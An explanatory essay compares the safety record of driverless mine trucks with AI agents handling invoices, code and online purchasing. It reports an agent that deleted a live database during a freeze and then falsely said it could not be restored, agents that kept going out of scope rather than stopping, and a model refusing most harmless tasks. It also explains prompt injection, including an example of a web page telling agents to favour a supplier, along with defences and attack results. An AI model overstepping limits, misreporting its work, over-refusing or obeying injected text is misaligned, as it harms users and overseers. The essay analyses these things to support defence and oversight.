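When applying one mine's safety record to another, the main task is to find how the two mines differ. Wet roads caused ten of the 53 published Western Australian truck incidents. If a new mine had wet roads five times as often and was otherwise identical, those ten would become 50 and the total would rise by about 75%. The published cases are not a representative sample, so this is only an illustration, but a mining company could do the same calculation with its own complete records. It could also find out before the trucks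 arrive whether the new mine needs better drainage or lower speeds.

A quarry owner has the same power to reorganise the site as a mine owner, but usually less money and space. Loading customers' trucks from a separate stockpile, away from the haul roads, would restore much of the segregation behind the mine's record. If customers have to share the haul roads, the mine's record doesn't cover encounters with their drivers, and the quarry needs new evidence about how safely the autonomous machines handle them.

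That evidence would come slowly. Five trucks each working 6,000 hours a year would total 30,000 hours. At the rate of Jimblebar's driverless trucks, they would have about two contacts with other machines a year. Quarries would need to pool their records to learn much from them.

Under the cautious statistical method, a machine's record in a mine does not justify any confidence in its safety on a city street. In the model that Zhao and colleagues use, an assessor who is 90% confident in the machine's design must also believe there is more than a 10% chance that the new place is no more dangerous than the old one. Otherwise, the method can't guarantee any confidence, however long the record. Few people would put the chance that a city street is no more dangerous than a closed haul road anywhere near 10%.

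Evidence about individual parts can still be useful for vehicles on streets, because years of heat, dust and vibration in a pit are a good test of whether a lidar unit or a brake controller will last.

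## Which site conditions can be rebuilt for AI agents inside one organisation?

A company can rebuild most of a mine's site conditions for an AI agent that works on the company's own systems. It can limit the agent's tools and data, test it on copies, record everything it does and switch it off. Parts of this are easier than in a mine, because software takes little effort to copy and many mistakes in it are easy to undo. Drawing a clear boundary around the agent's task is harder, and so is keeping human approval meaningful when there is a lot to approve.

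### An agent that handles invoices

Business Central, a Microsoft program that companies use for accounts and purchasing, includes an agent for suppliers' invoices. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the work starts when a supplier or employee emails a PDF invoice to a mailbox the agent monitors. After an employee called the agent supervisor reviews the email, the agent extracts the text, looks for the supplier in the company's records and suggests which account each line belongs to. It puts its suggestions and reasons in a draft for the supervisor to review. The agent can turn the reviewed draft into a purchase invoice, but it can't post the invoice (enter it permanently in the accounts) unless a person approves.

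If the agent can't identify the supplier, it stops and asks for help. The supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record, but the record stays blocked until someone releases it, and companies usually phone the new supplier's finance department first.

The agent moves through the program's pages and fills in fields much as an employee would, with a language model choosing each step instead of a fixed script. Unlike a haul truck, which keeps to its reserved stretch of road, the agent can go wherever its permissions allow, so those permissions matter a great deal.

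Microsoft also limits the work the agent takes on. The agent handles at most 100 emails and 500 invoices a day and skips any PDF longer than ten pages. It doesn't match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies, so the people approving its drafts must still check that the company ordered the goods and that the price makes sense.

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes tests on hundreds of invoice scenarios, some malicious, but gives no error rates. Even if 300 tests produced no serious errors, the rule of three implies that the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, or five invoices a day at the daily limit of 500.

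### The three site conditions in software

| Site condition | In a mine | For an agent inside a company | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow operating domain | Mapped roads and few kinds of traffic | A short list of permitted tools, data and tasks | PDF invoices from one mailbox, within daily limits |
| Segregation | Locked areas and separate roads | Isolated environments and separate test systems | Drafts stay apart from posted accounts, and new suppliers stay blocked |
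| Owner control | One company sets the rules, trains people and can stop the fleet | One accountable operator with logs, trained staff and a stop switch | The agent has its own user identity, a timeline shows its steps, and administrators can disable it |

The surest way to narrow an agent's domain is to leave a tool out. An agent with no way to make payments can't pay anyone, even if it misreads an invoice. Limiting a tool is nearly as good, for example by letting the agent read bank details but not change them.

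These limits depend on the settings that enforce them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a written policy that allows an agent only to read data, while its credential (the digital key that gives it access) also lets it make changes. This is like a mine map that doesn't match the road, but the mismatch is easier to find because a program can compare the policy with the actual settings.

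A mine uses segregation to protect people from trucks, while a company uses it mainly to protect live records (the ones the business depends on) from an agent. The company can keep the agent away from these records very thoroughly during testing. But the agent eventually has to affect live records to be useful, and from then on the company relies on drafts, blocked records and approvals.

Owner control is also incomplete. The company can choose who may give the agent work, stop a task halfway and disable the agent. But it doesn't build the agent, and a new version of the underlying model can change how the agent behaves. A mine that buys its trucks has a similar problem with software updates. Some of what the agent reads, such as suppliers' invoices, also comes from outside the company. Microsoft recommends keeping the mailbox internal, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot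 possible fraud.

### The Replit database

The best-known failure of separation happened in July 2025, when an AI agent from the company Replit deleted an app's live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building the app with the agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

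Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But SaaStr had not realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data, and that the agent could write to it. A separate development database would have protected the live data even if the agent did not follow the warnings.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. SaaStr blames the false claim partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked after seeing empty query results. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an error without any record of what caused it.

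Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, he said the company had begun separating development and live databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

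The separation is now fairly strict. According to Replit's documentation, the agent works on the development database. It can't modify the live database and can consult it only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes in the database's structure to the live one. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval.

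This would have prevented the deletion in 2025, but it leaves some risk at the approval step. If the agent has renamed a column, for example, the user must confirm that it is a rename when publishing, or the live data in that column is lost. Someone who approves the change without reading it can still lose data. Replit has limited the danger to publication, when the user has a warning and a copy to test on.

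### What is easier than in a mine

A company can keep a far more exact record of an agent than a mine can of a truck and everything around it. The invoice agent's timeline shows when it received an email, what it extracted and what it decided. The company could use such logs to count how often the agent dealt with an unknown supplier, asked for help or had a draft corrected. Farm safety researchers are still trying to get this measure of exposure for driverless tractors. However, the log isn't a reliable guide to why the agent did something.

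Rehearsal is even easier to rebuild. Rare situations take a long time to accumulate on a closed site, but a company can pick 300 unusual invoices from its archive, or invent them, and run them through a copy of the system in an afternoon. For the archived invoices, it can then compare the agent's drafts with what its staff did at the time.

An organisation can also run a live trial without consequences by having the agent process real cases while people continue to make the decisions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes such a trial at a Vietnamese bank. The agent, which screened new customers, missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would have been liable for the missed matches if it had relied on the agent.

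Rehearsals can miss problems because old invoices don't include kinds that first appear next year, and a copy of the system may lack some of the live system's complications. The same agent can also respond differently to the same input, so the company has to repeat each test. Running 300 invoices ten times each shows how consistent the agent is, but it still tests the agent on only 300 invoices.

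Many of an AI agent's actions are easy to reverse, unlike a truck rollover. An employee can delete a bad draft, and Replit can recover a live database for seven days after someone removes it. Where an action would be permanent, a company can often add a reversible stage before it. Safin and Balta (2026) call this write staging in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. The agent writes to a provisional record, which becomes official only when someone confirms it.

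### What is harder

A mine's software can use GPS to calculate whether a truck has crossed a boundary, but an agent has to interpret a request to determine whether it belongs to "handling invoices". For example, a supplier may send one PDF that contains an invoice, a change of bank details and a complaint. Hsu and colleagues want an agent to detect when it has left its domain and then stop, refuse or ask for help, and they propose testing this directly. This has to rely partly on the language model, which is the least predictable part of the system. Permissions help because they still apply when the model misclassifies a request.

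Stopping can also be unsafe. The invoice agent can stop at almost any point and leave, at worst, an unfinished draft. But an agent that sends a payment and stops before recording it may pay the same invoice again the next time it runs. The company therefore needs to design a safe stop for each kind of task.

Mistakes can also multiply before anyone notices. A wrong rule about sales tax would affect every invoice the agent handled that day. Agents that share a faulty setting all have the fault at once, as trucks with the same software do. Separate agents can also do things together that none could do alone. Hsu and colleagues describe a group in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

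A company may not know how many agents it has, whereas a mine can count its trucks. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues argue that such a platform needs its own limits, which every agent built on it inherits. A well-designed platform could then protect thousands of agents, but a defect in it would weaken the protection for all of them.

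### Writing down an agent's domain

Several researchers have proposed giving AI agents an operational design domain like a driverless car's. The idea predates most of today's agents. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023, reposted June 2026), Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model for every possible use. She wanted AI assessors to be as specific as aviation authorities, which certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

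Khlaaf's checklist covers the area of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors use it to look for hazards, then rank them by multiplying severity by likelihood. For the invoice agent, they might compare a common small error, such as the wrong expense account, with a rare large one, such as a payment to a fraudster. Khlaaf doesn't say how to estimate the likelihoods, which is the hardest part, and the method is still a proposal.

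Hsu and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for banks and other financial companies. Their reliability profile makes a claim about one agent as a particular company has set it up, and the claim has four parts:

- how much the agent does without a person, on a scale from T0 (no actions) to T4 (no approval at the time of acting)
- its operational design domain
- the kinds of action it may and may not take
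- the controls around it, from a catalogue of 55

They list 52 possible domains, from mortgage applications to margin calls. They also sort actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard each action is to undo. Reading a file has no side effects, a draft is fully reversible, an email to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible.

The invoice agent would probably be T2, which means a person approves every material action. Its profile would allow it to read, analyse, draft and keep some internal records, but not to move money. In the scheme's two worked examples, a profile lasts for a month or until the model, tools or controls change materially. A company can issue a profile based on its own documents, run its own tests or pay an independent assessor to test the agent. The overall rating is that of the part with the weakest evidence, so thorough testing of the controls doesn't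 raise it if the domain is untested.

This would fill the gap that the mining standard ISO 17757 leaves, because outsiders could see which conditions an agent's record depended on. But the scheme is a working draft from September 2026, and nobody has piloted it yet. The first planned test will check only whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

Tuan and Sanyal's agent operational envelope is more formal, with five components written ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. The examples for the invoice agent are illustrative.

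| Component | Meaning | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π, permissions | Actions the agent may take | Create a draft, ask for help |
| Σ, domain scope | Subjects it may reason about | Suppliers' invoices |
| Φ, safety properties | Conditions that must always hold | Never release a blocked supplier |
| Γ, governance constraints | Regulations that limit its decisions | Tax and record-keeping rules |
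| Λ, autonomy level | How independently it may act | Suggest, plan, execute or delegate |

A run of the agent complies with the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the scope, and satisfies all the safety properties and regulations. A company could check much of this automatically from the log. The compliance test does not cover the autonomy level, so an agent that skipped a required approval could pass unless the company also wrote that approval into the safety properties.

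Tuan and Sanyal tested only one part of their framework, the generation of test scenarios. They had a language model write scenarios from a structured description of an industry and its rules, then compared these with scenarios from simpler prompts. In the main pilot of 1,800 scenarios, their method covered 48% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for prompts based on invented users and 41% for prompts that gave only the agent's role and industry. The advantage over the role-and-industry prompts could be due to chance, and the method was no better at catching planted faults.

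Their certificate and the gate that would block uncertified agents are still proposals. The certificate would require scenarios that cover 95% of the applicable rules, about twice what the pilot achieved, and no agent in the pilot reached the proposed pass mark. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The weak results still suggest that writing down an agent's domain is much easier than testing all of it.

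Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, are concerned with when to make each check. A user layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions and the rules before it looks at the current situation. An operational layer then checks whether that situation is inside the operational design domain, which they extend to include authorisation and privacy. A functional layer monitors the actions as they happen. Each layer relies on the one before, so the probability that a run is safe is

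*P*(safe) = *p*(U) × *p*(O | U) × *p*(F | O, U),

where U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional layers do their jobs. If each probability were 99%, the whole system would be safe about 97% of the time.

Bensalem and colleagues' main example is a care robot visiting residents' rooms, but the order of checks also suits the invoice agent. A plan to process an invoice can be proper and still have to stop because someone blocked the supplier that morning. They have not tested the design. They also admit that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well, because an agent's steps depend on one another and the estimates need redoing when the model changes. If the same model runs several layers, one weakness could defeat them all.

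### Freedom to act and human oversight

An agent that can do more needs closer supervision because its mistakes can cause more harm. The more independently it works, the fewer chances people have to correct it. Safin and Balta plot this trade-off on two five-level scales, one for what an agent can see and change and one for how independently it works. An agent that only reads new legislation and writes briefings can reasonably work alone. One that updates official records may also be acceptable if a person triggers every step. An agent that takes irreversible actions with no human involvement is the hardest to justify.

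A company can limit what an agent can do by removing tools, restricting them or staging their writes. It can involve people more by adding a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses, or an escalation rule, under which the agent pauses only when it is unsure. It can also reduce human involvement by giving a person's subtask to another agent.

Safin and Balta describe a public body that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first, an expert approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the organisation began sending only low-confidence cases to an expert. That was sensible because the receiving department can notice a misdirected document and send it on. It would be riskier for payments, because escalation misses the cases in which the agent is confident and wrong. The paper gives no error rates for either arrangement, and its scales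 have not been validated.

Human approval is also limited by reviewers' time. If a supervisor spent two minutes on each of the invoice agent's 500 daily drafts, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours. If 2% of the drafts, or ten a day, contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches 90% of these lets one through each day. Under the same written procedure, a hurried reviewer who catches half lets five through.

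Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how people actually supervise it. If the logs show that reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, the agent would lose its T2 rating and count as more autonomous. They also suggest planting harmless errors among the drafts to see how many the reviewers catch, while software keeps the errors from taking effect. A mine couldn't safely run a similar test of its drivers' attention, because it would have to send trucks towards them. The sample of planted errors would need to be fairly large, because a reviewer who caught 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%.

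Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that works without approval but has a well-tested safe state can be safer than one whose supervisor has stopped paying attention. They don't measure this, but it fits the collision at Wilpinjong, which two people in the control station didn't prevent. A company would probably do better to let the agent make reversible changes without approval and have people review only the few that are hard to undo. If 20 of the 500 invoices came from new suppliers, a careful ten-minute check of each would take a little over three hours.

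Microsoft plans to eventually make some of the invoice agent's review steps optional. Whether that is safe depends on which steps are skipped. Skipping the review of a routine draft is a small risk if someone still approves the posting, but releasing a new supplier automatically would remove the main protection against fraud.

### How organisations restrict agents in practice

Most organisations that use agents seem to allow them little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge and dealt with it mainly through the design of the surrounding system. The survey is a year old, and developers may have relaxed some of these limits as models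 improved.

Financial companies also tend to keep a person between the agent and the final action. At the bank DBS, agents draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes that people have reviewed. Hsu and colleagues take these figures from the companies' own reports, which show how widely companies use this arrangement but not how well it works.

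Regulators differ in how much guidance they give. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and its industry partners published a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. In April, US banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk. American banks are therefore freer to set their own limits, which makes those limits harder for outsiders to compare.

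As with the mines, a good safety record from agents like these would leave open how much of the safety came from the agents and how much from the conditions they worked in. If Stripe's agent-written code causes few failures, the reviewers deserve some of the credit, and the published figure counts only the changes they accepted. The number of changes they rejected, and why, would be better evidence of what the agent can safely do without review.

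## What is missing when an AI agent works on the open internet?

An AI agent on the open internet lacks most of the protections that a company can build around an agent working on company systems. Its operator can still limit its tools, log its actions and switch it off. But strangers write much of what the agent reads, other people own the systems it acts on, and some of its mistakes cannot be undone. Allowlists, spending limits and insurance partly make up for this, but the defences with the strongest guarantees also prevent the agent from finishing some tasks.

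### An agent that buys paper

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier of printer paper and place an order. The agent reads a dozen suppliers' websites, emails three suppliers for quotes and pays one. It is an open-world agent, meaning that it reads material from parties its operator does not control and acts on their systems.

An AI agent on the open internet has a very wide operating domain. Microsoft's invoice agent reads PDFs from one mailbox, but a supplier's website can contain anything from a price list to a chatbot, and it may change from one day to the next. Most of the segregation also disappears, because an email to a supplier reaches a stranger as soon as the agent sends it.

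A company that uses an agent controls only its own systems. The office manager can't redesign a supplier's order form or make the supplier cancel an order. A mine trains everyone who drives near its trucks and can send away anyone who breaks the rules, but the salesperson who answers an agent's email has had no training, never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know that one wrote the email.

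### Prompt injection

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into material that a language model processes, so that the model departs from its intended behaviour. For example, a supplier might add a line to its web page telling any agent that reads it to recommend that supplier. The attack can work because the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which to obey.

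Ordinary haulage has no equivalent to this. A rock on a haul road can stop a truck but can't change its destination, because the truck gets its orders from the control room by radio and learns about the road separately, through its sensors. Someone could break into the radio network, but that would be an attack on the mine's equipment. The paper-buying agent, by contrast, has to read strangers' text to do its job.

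### Defences that restrict the agent

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or they can limit what the agent can do if it follows them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour limits, because training gives no guarantee. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

The paper describes six designs that apply the rule to some degree. In the simplest, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent commits to a plan before reading anything untrusted. A web page then couldn't make the paper-buying agent email a fourth company, although it could still influence the content of the three planned emails. A stricter design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a simple value, such as a number, so a dishonest supplier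 could lie about its price but do little else.

Each design rules out some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model probably cannot offer reliable guarantees.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a version of their rule. When an agent first reads untrusted material, permanently withdrawing the tools that an injection could misuse is enough to stop a defined class of attacks, however the model behaves. The proof covers injections that each trigger one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover an untrusted planner or a tool whose reply depends on the call. The restriction would also prevent the paper-buying agent from ordering as soon as it opened a supplier's website.

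CaMeL, a defence published in 2025, is designed to keep more of the agent's usefulness. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as a price. The program uses these values without passing them to the first model. The software running the program tracks where each value came from and can block actions such as sending private data to someone with no right to see it.

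Defences of this kind have cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A newer test, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), ran five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks in teams where one agent delegates work to others. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

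They also ran 949 attacks against each model in a team version of AgentDojo. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No added defence | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
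| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction from a trusted agent. Protecting each agent separately therefore doesn't protect the whole group. The extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced task success by another 3.2 points on average.

The newest models resisted most attacks without added defences. Flash Lite's low figure is less impressive, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and was probably too weak to carry out many of the attackers' tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because in larger tests, attackers who adapted to the model beat every leading model tested. Fable 5 was so cautious that it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a well-known security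 test.

Results are worse when the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of the 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without CaMeL, it completed 31 with CaMeL on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The higher figure applies only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

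*INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that type commands directly into a computer, reports even less encouraging results. One access-control system cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models, and a simplified control in the style of CaMeL barely changed the success rate of attacks. Only a defence trained into the model made a measurable difference. *INFUSE* used its own adaptations of the other two defences, so the original versions might do better.

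Kolluri and colleagues object to judging a defence only by how many tasks the agent still completes. An undefended agent usually has to ask a person before doing anything important, so a fair comparison also counts approvals. A basic defence reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks, and their own design reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. If an email contains ten jobs, for example, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but the user is vouching for everything in the email and needs to read it properly first.

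### When stopping doesn't help

The paper-buying agent can stop at any moment, as a haul truck can, but stopping does not recall the messages and payments it has already sent. "An email sent cannot be unsent", according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). A second email can correct the first, but the recipient will still have read the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible too.

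*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the party undoing the action must already have the power to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An order placed on a supplier's website usually fails the last two conditions, because the supplier owns the order system and its staff have seen the order.

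Of 536 classified tools that agents can use, 333 are in the safest class, which is essentially for reading information. Of the other 203, 115 (57%) are in the class that is hardest to recover from. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 of 148 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft labels indicated, so the true share in the hardest class may be higher.

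Agents use the harmless tools far more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a day would still take four irreversible ones. Nearly half the actions in the sample were in software engineering, which is a favourable setting, and Anthropic's own model classified them.

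Researchers have paid little attention to undoing agents' mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a way to reverse an agent's decisions or their effects. Methods for reversing effects on outside systems, such as payments, were even rarer.

An agent also has to recognise when it should stop. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 documented incidents in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside their approved scope. In 13 of them, the agent carried on instead of stopping.

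Bouke's model shows why persistence matters. Suppose an agent faces a task that it can't complete within its permissions. On each attempt, it has a chance *e* of doing something out of scope and a chance *g* of stopping safely. Otherwise it tries again. The probability that it goes out of scope within *K* attempts is

*F*(*K*) = *e*/(*e* + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)*ᴷ*].

If *e* is 0.1% and *g* is 0.9%, an agent with unlimited attempts has a 10% chance of eventually going out of scope. If the agent is less likely to give up, and *g* is also 0.1%, the chance rises to 50%. With a limit of ten attempts, it is about 1% in both cases. These numbers are only illustrative, but a simple cap on retries may make up for much of an agent's poor judgement about when to give up.

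### Situations nobody can list

A checklist can cover most of the situations a truck may encounter. For an agent that uses a computer as a person does, Foerster and colleagues consider the number of possible situations effectively unbounded, because every program, page layout and earlier action can combine with every other. Even basic actions have no fixed effect. A click at one point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open another website, depending on what is there. An operational envelope like those proposed for in-house agents can list the tools such an agent may use, but not the circumstances in which it will use them.

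The problem is smaller for individual steps, because a planner can prepare for cookie notices, which are common, and for clicks that sometimes fail. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' tests averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo's simpler tasks. About half of each plan was contingency code that never ran. This is a reasonable way to handle common surprises, but it works only for those the planner anticipated.

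### A framework for agents that cross boundaries

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework, commissioned by the Australian government, for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. It sorts deployments by how much governance the agents are sure to share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting another agent | Closest physical equivalent |
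|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It comes from the same organisation | A mine |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement | Everyone has accepted the shared rules | A quarry whose customers follow its site rules |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or none | A public road without traffic law or licences |

The physical equivalents are not part of the framework, and the last one shows how much order a real road still has. An organisation's tier depends on where it uses its agent, not on how capable the agent is. A company could move the same agent from the top row to the bottom by giving it web access.

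An organisation that wants to use an agent in an open environment has two main options. One is to restrict the agent to narrow tasks, such as giving standard answers or extracting data from claim forms. Reid and colleagues find that this makes the agent more controllable and less able to cause harm, but "far less general purpose". Mines accept the same trade-off when they use trucks that can only haul ore.

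The alternative is to keep a general-purpose agent and rely on voluntary standards, shared identity registries and reputation systems. These are mostly immature, so Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as a possible adversary.

The framework is based on an analysis of research and interviews, without a test of which controls work. But the interviews suggest that many companies have chosen narrow agents for outside work. By mid-2026, agents that dealt with the public mostly processed documents or answered routine questions, and it was unclear what a company would gain by giving them more freedom.

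Companies may also have to deal with outside AI agents without choosing to. A customer-service system that was tested with human customers increasingly receives requests from customers' AI agents, and the company has no reliable way to make those agents identify themselves.

### Substitutes for an owner

Identification could do part of the job of the transmitter in a site-aware vehicle. If every agent carried a credential tied to an accountable person, others would know whom to complain to. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Without such credentials, one person can have thousands of their agents praise another of their agents. A credential would identify the person responsible for an agent but would not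 show whether the agent is safe.

Payment networks are further along because they already have central rules. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. The payment is then under something like federated governance, even when the agent does the rest of its work on the open internet.

A list of approved counterparties restores some segregation. The office manager could let the agent read any website but pay only suppliers on the list. Waghmare and Sufi tested a related rule on recordings of earlier agent runs. Once an agent had read data, it needed approval to send anything to a destination not on its list. This rule would have paused all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, while a rule that required approval only before changes would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, each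 rule produced about 1,900 approval requests, and the first produced nine more than the second. The test used an empty list, so it doesn't show how well a real list would work. A list also hinders tasks that involve finding someone new.

A spending limit of $200 a day caps the money one agent can lose, but 1,000 agents with the same fault could together lose $200,000 a day. Reid and colleagues also suggest limits on how fast an agent acts and how often it uses each tool. None of these limits would help much if an agent emailed a confidential document to the wrong company, because a single message would be enough to cause the harm.

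Delays are more useful for messages. Holding every outgoing email for ten minutes gives a person or a monitoring program time to cancel it, but this only helps if one of them checks it before it goes out. A ten-minute delay would hardly matter to the paper order, but it could cause an agent to miss the last seat on a flight.

Liability encourages operators to add these protections and can compensate people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Anyone harmed must first find out whose agent did it, which is another reason to want identification. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists proposals that include indemnities, public backstops and legal rules for tracing an agent's actions to a person. Some harms would still be hard to assign to anyone because they arise from many agents each doing something reasonable.

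Insurers could take over part of an owner's role by refusing to cover agents without proper tests and controls. They did something similar for electricity when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agent risk is now covered, without being priced, by policies written for other purposes, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones, since the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause claims across many of them at once.

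Trout and colleagues still think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share data and standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the forecast deserves some caution. Their account of the obstacles is more persuasive, because it makes that company's product harder to sell.

### Could agents earn trust as robotaxis did?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though Waymo doesn't own the streets or train the pedestrians. An optimist could reasonably expect open-world agents to progress the same way, starting with small tasks and taking on more as their record grows.

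Something like this is already happening with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In about 20% of sessions, new users let it work without approving each action. Among users with 750 sessions, the share is more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they are still paying attention. Agents can gain experience much faster than cars, and the attack results above show that newer models can be much harder to fool.

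But users' willingness to approve measures their confidence, not safety. Waymo's case rests on miles driven, crashes that outsiders can check and a human crash rate for the same streets. Comparable figures for agents don't seem to exist. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 26 fully recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome. None published everything needed to estimate how the risk of leaving the approved scope builds up over repeated attempts. In Anthropic's data, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, so people would be partly responsible for even a spotless record.

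Waymo also runs its whole fleet, which no model developer does. Anthropic can't reliably tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same task, so it often can't see what an agent did from start to finish. An agent's surroundings also change quickly. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests when it has few rivals, then six months later competes with dozens of agents that have learned new tactics.

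Deliberate attacks are the biggest difference. Most crashes are accidents, so a low crash rate over many miles predicts the rate on similar roads well. If an agent resists 949 attacks out of 949, the rule of three puts its failure rate against similar attacks below about 0.3%. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random. If one wording in a thousand works, a persistent attacker can search for it and then use it against every agent built on the same model.

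A good record could still justify trusting open-world agents to avoid ordinary mistakes. The operator of the paper-buying agent could publish how many orders the agent placed, how many were wrong and how often human buyers make the same errors. This evidence would be much like Waymo's, and it could justify a higher spending limit. It would not justify removing the list of approved suppliers, which limits the damage when someone finds wording that tricks the agent.
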